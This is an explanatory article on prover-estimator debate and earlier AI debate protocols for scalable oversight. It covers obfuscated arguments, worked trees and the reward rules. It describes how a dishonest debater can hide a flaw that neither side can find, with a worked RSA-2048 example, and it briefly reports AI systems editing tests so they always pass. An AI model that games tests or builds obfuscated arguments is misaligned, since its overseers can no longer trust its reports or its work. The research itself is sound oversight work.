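# Prover-estimator debate and the stability condition on arguments

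## Judging hard questions by recursive debate

Prover-estimator debate is a protocol for judging an AI system's answers to questions that people cannot check themselves. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks the case for its answer into smaller claims. A second AI, the estimator, estimates the probability of each claim. The prover then picks one claim, and the two repeat the process on it. After several rounds, a person judges a single small question. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. Three other researchers later found and fixed an error in its main theorem, and all six published the corrected version in July 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026). The protocol takes most of its vocabulary from earlier work on debate between AIs, which began in 2018.

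### A pull request nobody can read

Developers train AI systems partly by reward. A person or a program scores the system's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs can score some tasks well enough, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known one, but AI systems can exploit automatic scoring. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, AI systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass, and that some systems then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Many other tasks have no automatic score, so a person has to score the output and may not understand it. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate training feedback on AI outputs that are too complex for people to check directly. The usual plan, as UK AISI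 (the British government's AI Security Institute) describes it, is to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

Reviewers already struggle to read all of a large pull request, which is a bundle of code changes that an author asks to merge into a shared codebase. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company, and found that AI-assisted authoring adds to reviewers' burden, in part by increasing the number and size of pull requests. Using AI to review code was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Training a model to write code adds to this work, because every pull request it writes for practice needs a score. If tired reviewers approve whatever looks plausible, the model learns to write plausible-looking code, whether or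 not it is correct.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use this case to show how debate could help. One AI writes the pull request and a second AI reviews it. The reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding AI traces through the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewing AI then disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library function called there does not behave as the coding AI claims. The coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewing AI replies that the production environment runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A human judge can then look up which version production runs and reward the debater who was right, without needing to read the pull request.

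### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training on these debates, the system can answer questions without debating.

The debates are short because they follow a single line of argument. The full case for an answer may contain thousands of points and counterpoints, but a debater who attacks one point in effect wins or loses the whole debate on that point, and a debater who abandons a line to try another loses. This is harsher than a conversation between people who hope to learn from each other, but it suits a game between strong players, where the moves each side chose are evidence about the moves it passed over.

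Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with the task of counting primes. In a small version, one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the count in each half. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one must be wrong. She correctly gives four for 0 to 7 but wrongly gives three for 8 to 15, and Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits her three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She then claims one prime in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15, and Bob picks 14 to 15. Alice now has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15, the judge sees that it is three times five, and Bob wins. This debate took four rounds for 16 numbers. A debate over 2⁶⁴ numbers would take 64 rounds, and the judge would still have to check only some additions and one number.

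The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and their experiment was small. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one honestly and one not, and took turns revealing pixels to the network. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and both chose their moves by a search with full access to the judge, so the result is evidence about near-optimal play in a very simple game and only weak evidence about trained models arguing in words.

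### Claims, trees and the judge

To prove results about debate, theorists model it as a tree of claims, each either true or false, rather than as a free exchange. A debater supports a claim with subclaims, which may have subclaims of their own. The tree's width, *q*, is the number of subclaims under each claim, and its depth, *d*, is the number of levels below the top claim. The claims at the bottom, called leaves, are small enough for the judge to settle.

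An aggregation rule (the papers write it *M_D*) connects the levels. It takes the truth values of the subclaims and returns the truth value of the claim above them. Everyone agrees on the rule before the debate starts, and it has to be simple. The most familiar rule is AND, under which a claim is true if all its subclaims are. Here is a tree of width 2 and depth 2 for the claim that a program ran correctly for four steps, when in fact step 3 went wrong:

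```
Steps 1-4 are correct: FALSE          (AND)
├── Steps 1-2 are correct: TRUE       (AND)
│   ├── Step 1 is correct: TRUE
│   └── Step 2 is correct: TRUE
└── Steps 3-4 are correct: FALSE      (AND)
    ├── Step 3 is correct: FALSE
    └── Step 4 is correct: TRUE
```

Any computation splits this way. A run of *T* steps gives a tree of width 2 and depth log₂ *T*, so a million steps need about twenty levels.

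Evidence about the world often combines more loosely. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug and the scientific literature on it, where the rule is a majority vote. With five studies the tree has width 5 and depth 1:

```
Most studies support the drug: TRUE           (majority)
├── Study 1 is sound and supports it: TRUE
├── Study 2 is sound and supports it: TRUE
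├── Study 3 is sound and supports it: TRUE
├── Study 4 is sound and supports it: TRUE
└── Study 5 is sound and supports it: FALSE
```

If study 1 has a fatal flaw, three of the five studies still support the drug, so the top claim stands. In the AND tree, by contrast, a single false leaf makes the top claim false. A verdict's stability is how well it survives small errors lower in the tree, and it matters a great deal for the prover-estimator guarantee.

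If the rule receives the correct answers to the subclaims, it must return the correct answer to the claim above. (It may also refuse a split that a person could not verify, and Li and colleagues have the debater who proposed such a split lose at once.) This requirement lets debate expose false answers. Suppose that Alice gives a false answer to the top claim. Her answers to the subclaims have to produce that false answer under the rule, or she contradicts herself and loses. If they were all correct, the rule would have returned the correct answer, so at least one of them is false. The same reasoning applies to that subclaim and to a false one beneath it, down to a leaf where the judge can see the error. An opponent who can find a false answer at each level therefore wins.

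Following one branch of the tree takes much less work than checking all of it. A tree of width *q* and depth *d* has *q^d* leaves, so ten subclaims per claim over six levels make a million leaves. A debate down one branch involves six choices and one question for the judge. The debaters produce only the part of the tree they need, as they go.

The theory models the judge as a judgment oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns yes or no. One can query the box but not look inside it, just as one can ask a person for a verdict without having a program that would reproduce it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain that classical theorems let a weak checker verify the work of a single, far more powerful prover, but only given a precise mathematical definition of correctness. Some of the best known of these theorems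 are false when the computation includes calls to a black box. Two competing provers can still make efficient checking possible. In this model the debaters may also query the oracle, and their access to it represents an AI's ability to predict accurately what a person would say. A debater may misreport its prediction, so a real person still answers the final question.

### What a protocol has to guarantee

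A debate protocol consists of the rules and the scoring. It needs completeness, which means the judge accepts an honest debater's true claims, and soundness, which means the judge rejects false claims. Either guarantee is trivial to get alone, because a judge can accept every claim to get completeness or reject every claim to get soundness.

In the 2024 definition, completeness protects honest debaters by requiring that, if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with at least some fixed probability above one half, whatever Bob does. Soundness protects the judge by requiring that, if the claim is false, an honest Bob can keep Alice's chance of winning below one half, whatever she does. Prover-estimator debate gives rewards of varying size instead of a win or loss, so it defines the two guarantees slightly differently. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns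 at least a set reward against any opponent, and soundness means that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a lower reward, on average over the questions. Training relies on the gap between these two rewards. If honesty reliably earns more than lying, a system that learns to maximise its reward should learn to be honest, but if the gap is tiny, it may need a vast number of debates to learn anything.

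A "suitable argument" must meet a condition on what the prover knows. Let A be the set of strategies available to the prover, such as everything a language model of a certain design and size could compute. A decomposition is A-provable if a single strategy in A correctly answers the original question and every subclaim in the tree. The formal definition allows the strategy to fail on a small fraction of questions. Suppose an AI writes a program that works and splits the claim "this program works" into sensible subclaims about each function, but cannot tell whether some of those subclaims are true. The top claim is true and the tree is valid, but the decomposition is not A-provable, so the completeness guarantee does not apply. The soundness guarantee cannot assume A-provability, because a dishonest prover can choose subclaims it does not know how to answer.

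### Debaters without limits

Irving and colleagues backed their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The judge can be any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P on its own, and those in NP if one AI supplies a solution for it to check. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge accepts?", and each further turn adds another layer of "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long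 it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

Under that assumption the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge must read. Take a computation written as a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates, about a million. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits for the gate's position and one bit each for its claimed output and two inputs, 23 bits in all. For every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

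All of this relies on Bob pointing to the right gate, or the right half of the number line. With unlimited computing power, Bob can work out whether each subclaim is true, so he always knows which answers are false. No real system can do that, and Li and colleagues observe that identifying the flawed subclaim may take far more computation than writing the subclaims did. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate raises the related objection that theory assuming debaters with unlimited computing power allows protocols in which an honest language model could win only by searching through all possible solutions.

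Making the debaters equally strong does not remove the difficulty. Irving and colleagues already wanted them closely matched, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and they suggested using the same model on both sides. But two copies of one model have the same limits, so Alice might write an argument whose flaw neither copy can find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) therefore addresses the case where both AIs have similar computing power. The 2018 theorem leaves open whether an honest debater can still win in that case, when finding the false subclaim may take far more computation than either side can do.

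## How a debater can hide a flaw that neither side can find

An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to an argument that both sides know to be false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened when people played the debate game. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the honest debater could only reply that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument splits a false claim into subclaims, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can find which. Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier, and *Debate update* found that human debaters could build such arguments frequently, in ordinary English, and in a form that looked like honest argument.

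### Physics questions and lay judges

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the experiments in an interview with Filan (2021). People who knew physics and had thought hard about the problems debated each other, and online workers who knew little physics judged them. This difference in knowledge represented the gap between a capable AI and its human overseers. The questions were short and confusing, such as what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges who read carefully but still found the physics hard, so they kept only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

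Early debates failed for simpler reasons. In free text, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from weak points, so the researchers made debaters state separate claims and continue the debate on one of them. The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" included a trapped bubble of air in one part of the argument and meant only the ice in another. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. The researchers also deducted a small part of a debater's score each time the debater chose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the error is reaches it after a few deductions and regains the lost score, but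 a dishonest debater who is only stalling never regains it.

These rules depend on the honest debater knowing where the error is. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has to guess, and is penalized for guessing. Cross-examination does not help, because a dishonest debater who does not know which of her subclaims is false can still answer consistently.

### How to build one

To defend her answer, the dishonest debater, Alice, picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. Both statements sound like things an honest debater would say. If her answer is wrong, at least one of them is false, but her opponent can't tell which without knowing whether the subclaim is true. Alice defends each statement the same way, with new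 subclaims, until the false one is hidden among many.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where the count is exact. Let F be a false claim, and let A, B and C be unrelated claims that are each as likely to be true as false. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Alice argues for F like this:

```
F
├── A
│   ├── B implies A
│   └── If (B implies A), then A
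└── A implies F
    ├── C implies (A implies F)
    └── If (C implies (A implies F)), then (A implies F)
```

Exactly one of the four statements at the bottom is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C:

| If the truth is | the false statement is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | If (B implies A), then A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | If (C implies (A implies F)), then (A implies F) |

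Someone who cannot tell whether A, B and C are true has a one-in-four chance of picking the false statement. A third round of splitting gives eight statements, one of them false, and ten rounds give 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branching points, nobody could tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every statement. Honest arguments were just as unwieldy. One already had about 30 statements when they had expanded less than half of the tree. The debaters' largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

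The evidence is a set of worked examples, with no count of debates won and lost. Barnes told Filan that the group had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this in general. They had written a number of such arguments and, after looking them over, judged that someone could get good at it with practice. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that obfuscation is a likely end point in some settings, because it emerged naturally in these experiments. But the people in the experiments were trying to find ways to break the rules, and nobody was training a model. The experiments still give a reason to worry about training, since a system rewarded for winning debates is also under pressure to find whatever wins.

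### A number whose factors nobody can find

In the clearest example, a computer shows that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors. If N is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A refined version of this check, the Miller–Rabin test, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of such numbers.

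The example needs a number that is too large to factor. The public record is an 896-bit number, whose two prime factors Weis (2026) gives in *RSA-896*. He found them on September 19, 2026, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The run took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* A 1,024-bit number would be a risky choice, because Google DeepMind's AI agents have found ways to make attacks on keys of that size cheaper, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. But RSA-2048, the 2,048-bit number that Barnes and Christiano used, is still too large to factor. The tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that it is about 35 billion times harder than the record, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Rumours of a much faster method spread in November, but America 2.0's *Has RSA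 encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published algorithm behind them.

Let N be RSA-2048, and let the question be whether N is prime. The debate runs under the older rule, in which Alice's opponent, Bob, has to pick the flawed subclaim:

1. Both debaters run the Miller–Rabin test and learn that N is composite. Alice claims that it is prime anyway.
2. N is the product of two large primes, and the smaller one lies below √N. Alice therefore has to defend the false claim that no number from 2 to √N divides N.
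3. She cuts this range into *q* intervals and claims that each contains no factor. She places the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them.
4. Exactly one of the *q* claims is false, which under the AND rule makes the whole argument false.
5. Bob has to pick the false claim. If he could do this reliably at every level, he would close in on the factor and so factor RSA-2048. He can only guess.
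6. Alice cuts the interval that Bob picked into *q* smaller ones and repeats her claims. If Bob guessed wrong, that interval really has no factor in it. Everything Alice says from then on can be true, and the judge at the bottom finds no mistake.

Bob has a 1/*q* chance of guessing right at each level and must guess right at all *d* levels, so his chance of winning is 1/*q^d*. This is no better than picking one leaf of the tree at random. With five intervals per level and four levels,

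1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/625, or 0.16%.

Alice wins the other 624 of 625 debates with a claim that both sides know to be false, so training on these debates would reward her for lying. In the real case, each level divides the number of candidates by five, so narrowing about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates to one takes about 441 levels, and Bob's chance of winning falls to about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

Bob would need hundreds of debates on the same question to have a good chance of hitting the one false leaf among 625. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many steps could instead have both sides write out their full arguments and check everything.

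Bob can also present his own case, the primality test and a proof that it works. Alice can reply that the proof must contain an error that she cannot find, which is what Bob is already saying about her intervals. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of N, so Alice's failure to find one counts against her. The honest side in the physics debates had no such obvious difference to point to.

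### Telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones

If the judge accepts every large argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, Alice wins with obfuscated arguments. But if the judge rejects every large argument that the opponent says has a hidden flaw, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano looked for a way to tell large honest arguments from obfuscated ones but could not find one. Checking individual steps rarely helps, because the steps of an honest argument are always correct and those of an obfuscated argument almost always are.

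Researchers considered two possible signs of obfuscation, both of which also appear in honest arguments. The first is that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a new argument for a lay judge. The second is that the argument is long and fails if any step is wrong, which is also true of many honest arguments.

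They concluded that debate remains trustworthy when an argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Suppose someone checks 30 randomly chosen leaves in a tree of 625. The chance of finding a false leaf is 4.8% if there is only one, and about 96% if a tenth of the leaves are false. An argument that only many errors could overturn is therefore fairly safe to trust even when nobody can read all of it. Prover-estimator debate later relied on a precise condition of this type.

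Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough. They wrote that to supervise AI systems that make such decisions, researchers would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or a way to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue each case. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may be right to be 90% sure of an answer, but still be unable to write, in a reasonable time, a step-by-step argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson.

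Limiting the debaters' computing power greatly reduces the range of questions that debate can settle. Debate can settle every question in PSPACE when the debaters have unlimited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA when the debaters are restricted to polynomial time. MA is the class of problems where one side can write out a proof of polynomial length and a checker that may use random numbers can verify it in polynomial time.

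### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, avoids obfuscation by requiring such a written proof. In its basic protocol, Alice writes out the complete transcript of her reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, without any narrowing down first. The judge looks at that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct; otherwise Bob wins.

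Bob no longer has to guess, because he can check the transcript one step at a time until he finds the error. If the reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, which grows only slightly faster than *T*. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the transcript is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

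Alice's intervals are useless under these rules. To support the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out a division for every candidate up to √N, about 2¹⁰²⁴ lines. If she omits a division or fakes a result, Bob can point to the gap or the false line. A debater who honestly says N is composite only has to write out the primality test, which takes a few thousand multiplications.

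Human judges do not always agree, so the 2024 paper also covers a judge whose answers vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning. For each study, Alice states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods, say three in four. If Bob thinks she is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long transcript, so the theorem limits their effect on the result. If no probability is off by more than *e*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* × *e*, for some number *K*. An average over many answers meets this condition with a small *K*, but the question of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because changing a single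 answer flips the result.

The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires roughly 20 million judgements. The theorem therefore describes how this number grows but is little help in estimating how many judgements a real debate would need.

The main drawback is that the debater has to write everything down, even when she is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that, for a pull request, the coding AI would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, Alice would have to write out all one million leaves for every training debate, while a debate that follows a single branch needs only 60 subclaims. The extra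 work is even greater when an AI reaches its answer by learned shortcuts, because the version that a person could check may be far longer than the AI's own computation.

Some correct conclusions may have no human-checkable argument short enough for anyone to write. The 2024 protocol cannot handle those conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an intermediate form of debate could, if the honest debater always had an efficient strategy and did not need a full transcript. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem by keeping the tree but asking Bob for probabilities instead of the location of the flaw.

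## The rules of prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The protocol doesn't assume that either player is honest, although *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the estimator as a trusted agent. Bob gains whatever Alice loses, so he will mislead her if that raises his score, and the scoring has to make honesty worthwhile for both players.

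A program called the verifier runs the debate. It makes the random draws, so neither player can influence them, and it keeps the score. Before the debate starts, everyone knows the question, the aggregation rule, the number of levels *d*, and a number called rho, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims may affect the claim above them.

### The moves

The debate opens with three moves:

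1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
3. The program draws a yes or a no at random, using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small reward.

The debate then runs for *d* rounds, numbered from *d* down to 1. Each round starts with one claim and the probability Bob has already given it. In the opening round, the claim is that the answer to the question is yes, even if Alice answered no.

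1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false among the subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination from this distribution and applies the aggregation rule to it. It compares the result with Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and Alice gains or loses accordingly.
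5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. Bob's probability for it carries down with it.

In round 0, at the bottom of the tree, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. The judge then decides whether the claim is true.

With two subclaims, Bob's joint distribution might look like this:

| Subclaim 1 | Subclaim 2 | Bob's probability |
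|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 |
| true | false | 0.2 |
| false | true | 0.1 |
| false | false | 0.1 |

The probability that carries down is the subclaim's marginal probability, which is the probability that it is true whether or not the other subclaim is. Subclaim 1 is true in the first two rows, so its marginal is 0.8. Subclaim 2 is true in the first and third, so its marginal is 0.7. In the 2025 version, Bob instead estimated each subclaim conditional on the draws for the earlier ones. Each extra subclaim doubles the number of rows in the table, from 32 for five subclaims to more than a million for 20, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *q* to stay fixed however long the question is.

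The program needs a random draw because the aggregation rule works on truth values, not probabilities. Under the AND rule, a draw from this table makes the claim above true 60% of the time, so Bob's new estimates imply a 60% probability for it. If he gave the claim 90% earlier, he has contradicted himself.

Alice no longer has to say which of her subclaims are true. She reveals her opinion only by saying whether Bob's estimate for a claim is too high or too low, and she does so before she sees his estimates for the subclaims.

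In the last round, a claim at the bottom may concern a few lines of a long argument that nobody has written out, such as one step of a computation. Alice must also supply those lines for the judge without any record of the debate so far, so that she can't tailor them to the point in dispute. The lines she would write for each bottom claim must all belong to a single argument, fixed in advance. Cross-examination in the human experiments served a similar purpose.

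### The rewards

Alice's reward has three parts:

```
Opening:               r^(d+1) × [1 if the draw matches A, otherwise 0]
Round k, from d to 1:  r^k × a_k × (M_D(z) − p_k)
Round 0:               a_0 × (O − p_0)
```

The symbols mean the following:

- *r* is 1/rho.
- *A* is Alice's answer to the question.
- *a_k* is her call in round *k*: +1 if she says that Bob's probability is too low, 0 for about right and −1 for too high.
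- *p_k* is the probability that Bob has already given for the claim in round *k*.
- *z* is the combination of truth values that the program draws, and *M_D(z)* is what the aggregation rule makes of it: 1 for true, 0 for false.
- *O* is the judge's verdict on the last claim, again 1 or 0.

Alice's total is the sum of the three parts, and Bob's total is the same number with the sign reversed.

Alice's expected opening reward depends on the probability Bob gives her answer. If she answers yes and he gives yes a probability of 0.9, the draw matches her answer nine times in ten, so she earns 0.9 × *r*^(*d*+1) on average.

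In the rounds after that, she earns a reward only by predicting how Bob's estimates will shift. Suppose that Bob has given a claim a probability of 0.7, and that *r^k* is 1/4 in this round. Alice's reward depends on her call and on the draw:

| Alice's call | The draw makes the claim true | The draw makes the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Too low (+1) | +0.075 | −0.175 |
| About right (0) | 0 | 0 |
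| Too high (−1) | −0.075 | +0.175 |

If Bob's estimates for the subclaims also imply 0.7 for the claim, all three calls earn nothing on average. For "too low", the sum is 0.7 × 0.075 − 0.3 × 0.175 = 0. But if his new estimates imply 0.9, then "too low" earns 0.9 × 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.05 on average, and "too high" loses as much. In general, her average reward in a round is

*r^k* × her call × (the probability Bob's new estimates imply − the probability he gave before).

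A single draw can go against her even when she is right, so the rewards mean something only as averages over many debates.

These rounds compare Bob's estimates only with each other. If he overrates a claim and then overrates its subclaims to match, he passes the check. He can keep this up until round 0, where his estimate is compared with the judge's verdict. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language account of the protocol, the judge decides in every round whether Bob has been consistent. But the formula needs only a random draw, an agreed rule and a subtraction, so a program can check consistency, and the human answers one question per debate.

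The factor in front of each reward is the stake. Since *r* is 1/rho, every stake is rho times the one before it. With rho = 2 and *d* = 2, the stakes are 1/8 for the opening, 1/4 and 1/2 for the two rounds, and 1 for the judge's verdict. With rho = 4 they are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The stakes have to grow so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate can win back what she lost earlier. (The 2025 account by Brown-Cohen and Irving counts the rounds upwards and uses an *r* greater than 2, so the stakes grow there too.)

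### A debate in which both sides are honest

Suppose the question is whether most of five studies support a drug, and four of them do. Each study took place in five hospitals, and a study counts as supporting the drug if patients who took it did better in most of those hospitals. Both levels of the tree therefore use a majority vote. Patients on the drug did better in four of the five hospitals in studies 1 to 4, but in only one in study 5. For majority votes that split four to one, rho is 2. The tree has two levels, so the stakes are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

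To keep the arithmetic simple, let Bob know all the answers. The debate could then go like this:

| Stage | Claim | Bob's probability | What happens | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Most studies support the drug | 1 | Alice answers yes, and the draw is yes | 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 |
| Round 2 | Most studies support the drug | 1 | Alice calls "too low" and lists the five studies. Bob is certain that the first four support the drug and the fifth does not. The majority vote returns true | 1/4 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
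| Round 1 | Study 2 supports the drug | 1 | Alice calls "too low" and lists the five hospitals. Bob is certain, and right, about each one. The majority vote returns true | 1/2 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Round 0 | Patients on the drug did better in hospital 4 | 1 | Alice calls "too low". The judge looks at the hospital's results and says that the claim is true | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

Alice finishes with 1/8 and Bob with −1/8.

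In the proof by Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, an honest Alice says "too low" for every true claim, even when Bob gives it a probability of 1, and "too high" for every false one. If Bob's probability is wrong, her call is correct. If it is exactly right, the difference in the brackets is zero, so she loses nothing by making the call.

She also always picks the subclaim where Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth. Bob has made no errors in this debate, so any choice gives the same result. If she had picked study 5 after round 2, Bob's probability would have been 0, she would have said "too high", and the majority vote over the hospitals would have returned false. Her reward would have been 1/2 × (−1) × (0 − 0), which is again zero.

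Bob loses 1/8 even though he makes no mistake. When all his estimates are correct, the only reward left is the opening one, which depends on whether Alice's answer was right. If she had answered no, the draw would not have matched and she would have finished with nothing.

The full tree has 30 subclaims below the question, 25 of them leaves. Alice wrote ten subclaims, and the judge looked at the results from one hospital.

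### Alice chooses where to look

In earlier protocols, Bob decided which part of Alice's case to attack. Prover-estimator debate gives this choice to Alice.

A dishonest Alice can steer the debate away from the part of her argument that she knows is false. But she is rewarded for errors in Bob's probabilities, so she gains nothing by moving to a safe subclaim that Bob has estimated well. To gain, she has to find a claim that Bob has misjudged and know whether his estimate is too high or too low.

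Choosing the subclaim was already difficult in the experiments with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the rules their team at OpenAI was using. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims and raised objections to the other's argument. Each then conceded or challenged the objections against them, and the debate continued on one of the challenged objections. The team had no settled way to pick that objection, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

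Under those rules, if one debater made an argument and the other could not show a flaw in it, the team treated the argument as correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes classic debate as a game in which a debater who cannot identify the flaw loses. A debater can exploit this default by making an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate reverses the default. Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and if neither player can find an error, Bob wins.

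### Bob never has to name the flaw

In the earlier example, Alice uses five intervals to defend the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob knows the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He also knows that exactly one of the five subclaims is false, but not which one.

Under the new rules he can state exactly that. Of the 32 possible combinations, five have a single false subclaim, and he gives each a probability of 1/5. Every combination the program can draw contains a false subclaim, so the AND rule always returns false. That agrees with the 0 he gave before, and Alice earns nothing in this round, whatever she calls.

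This works only because Bob gives a joint distribution. Each interval has a 4/5 chance of being free of factors. If Bob could give only these five separate probabilities, and the program drew each truth value independently, all five would come out true about 33% of the time, since (4/5)^5 ≈ 0.33. Alice could say that his 0 was too low and collect about a third of the stake, even though all his probabilities were reasonable.

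When Alice picks an interval, the 4/5 carries down with it. She now has the problem Bob used to have. The true answer for that interval is either yes or no, so 4/5 is wrong, but she cannot tell whether it is too high or too low without knowing where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors compare Bob's task to code review. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. In a prover-estimator debate about a pull request, Alice has to offer enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each test. If her code has a bug that neither of them can locate, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

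Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If her argument is correct but would fail if any one of its many subclaims were false, he can slightly lower the probability of each subclaim and make the whole argument look doubtful. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments.

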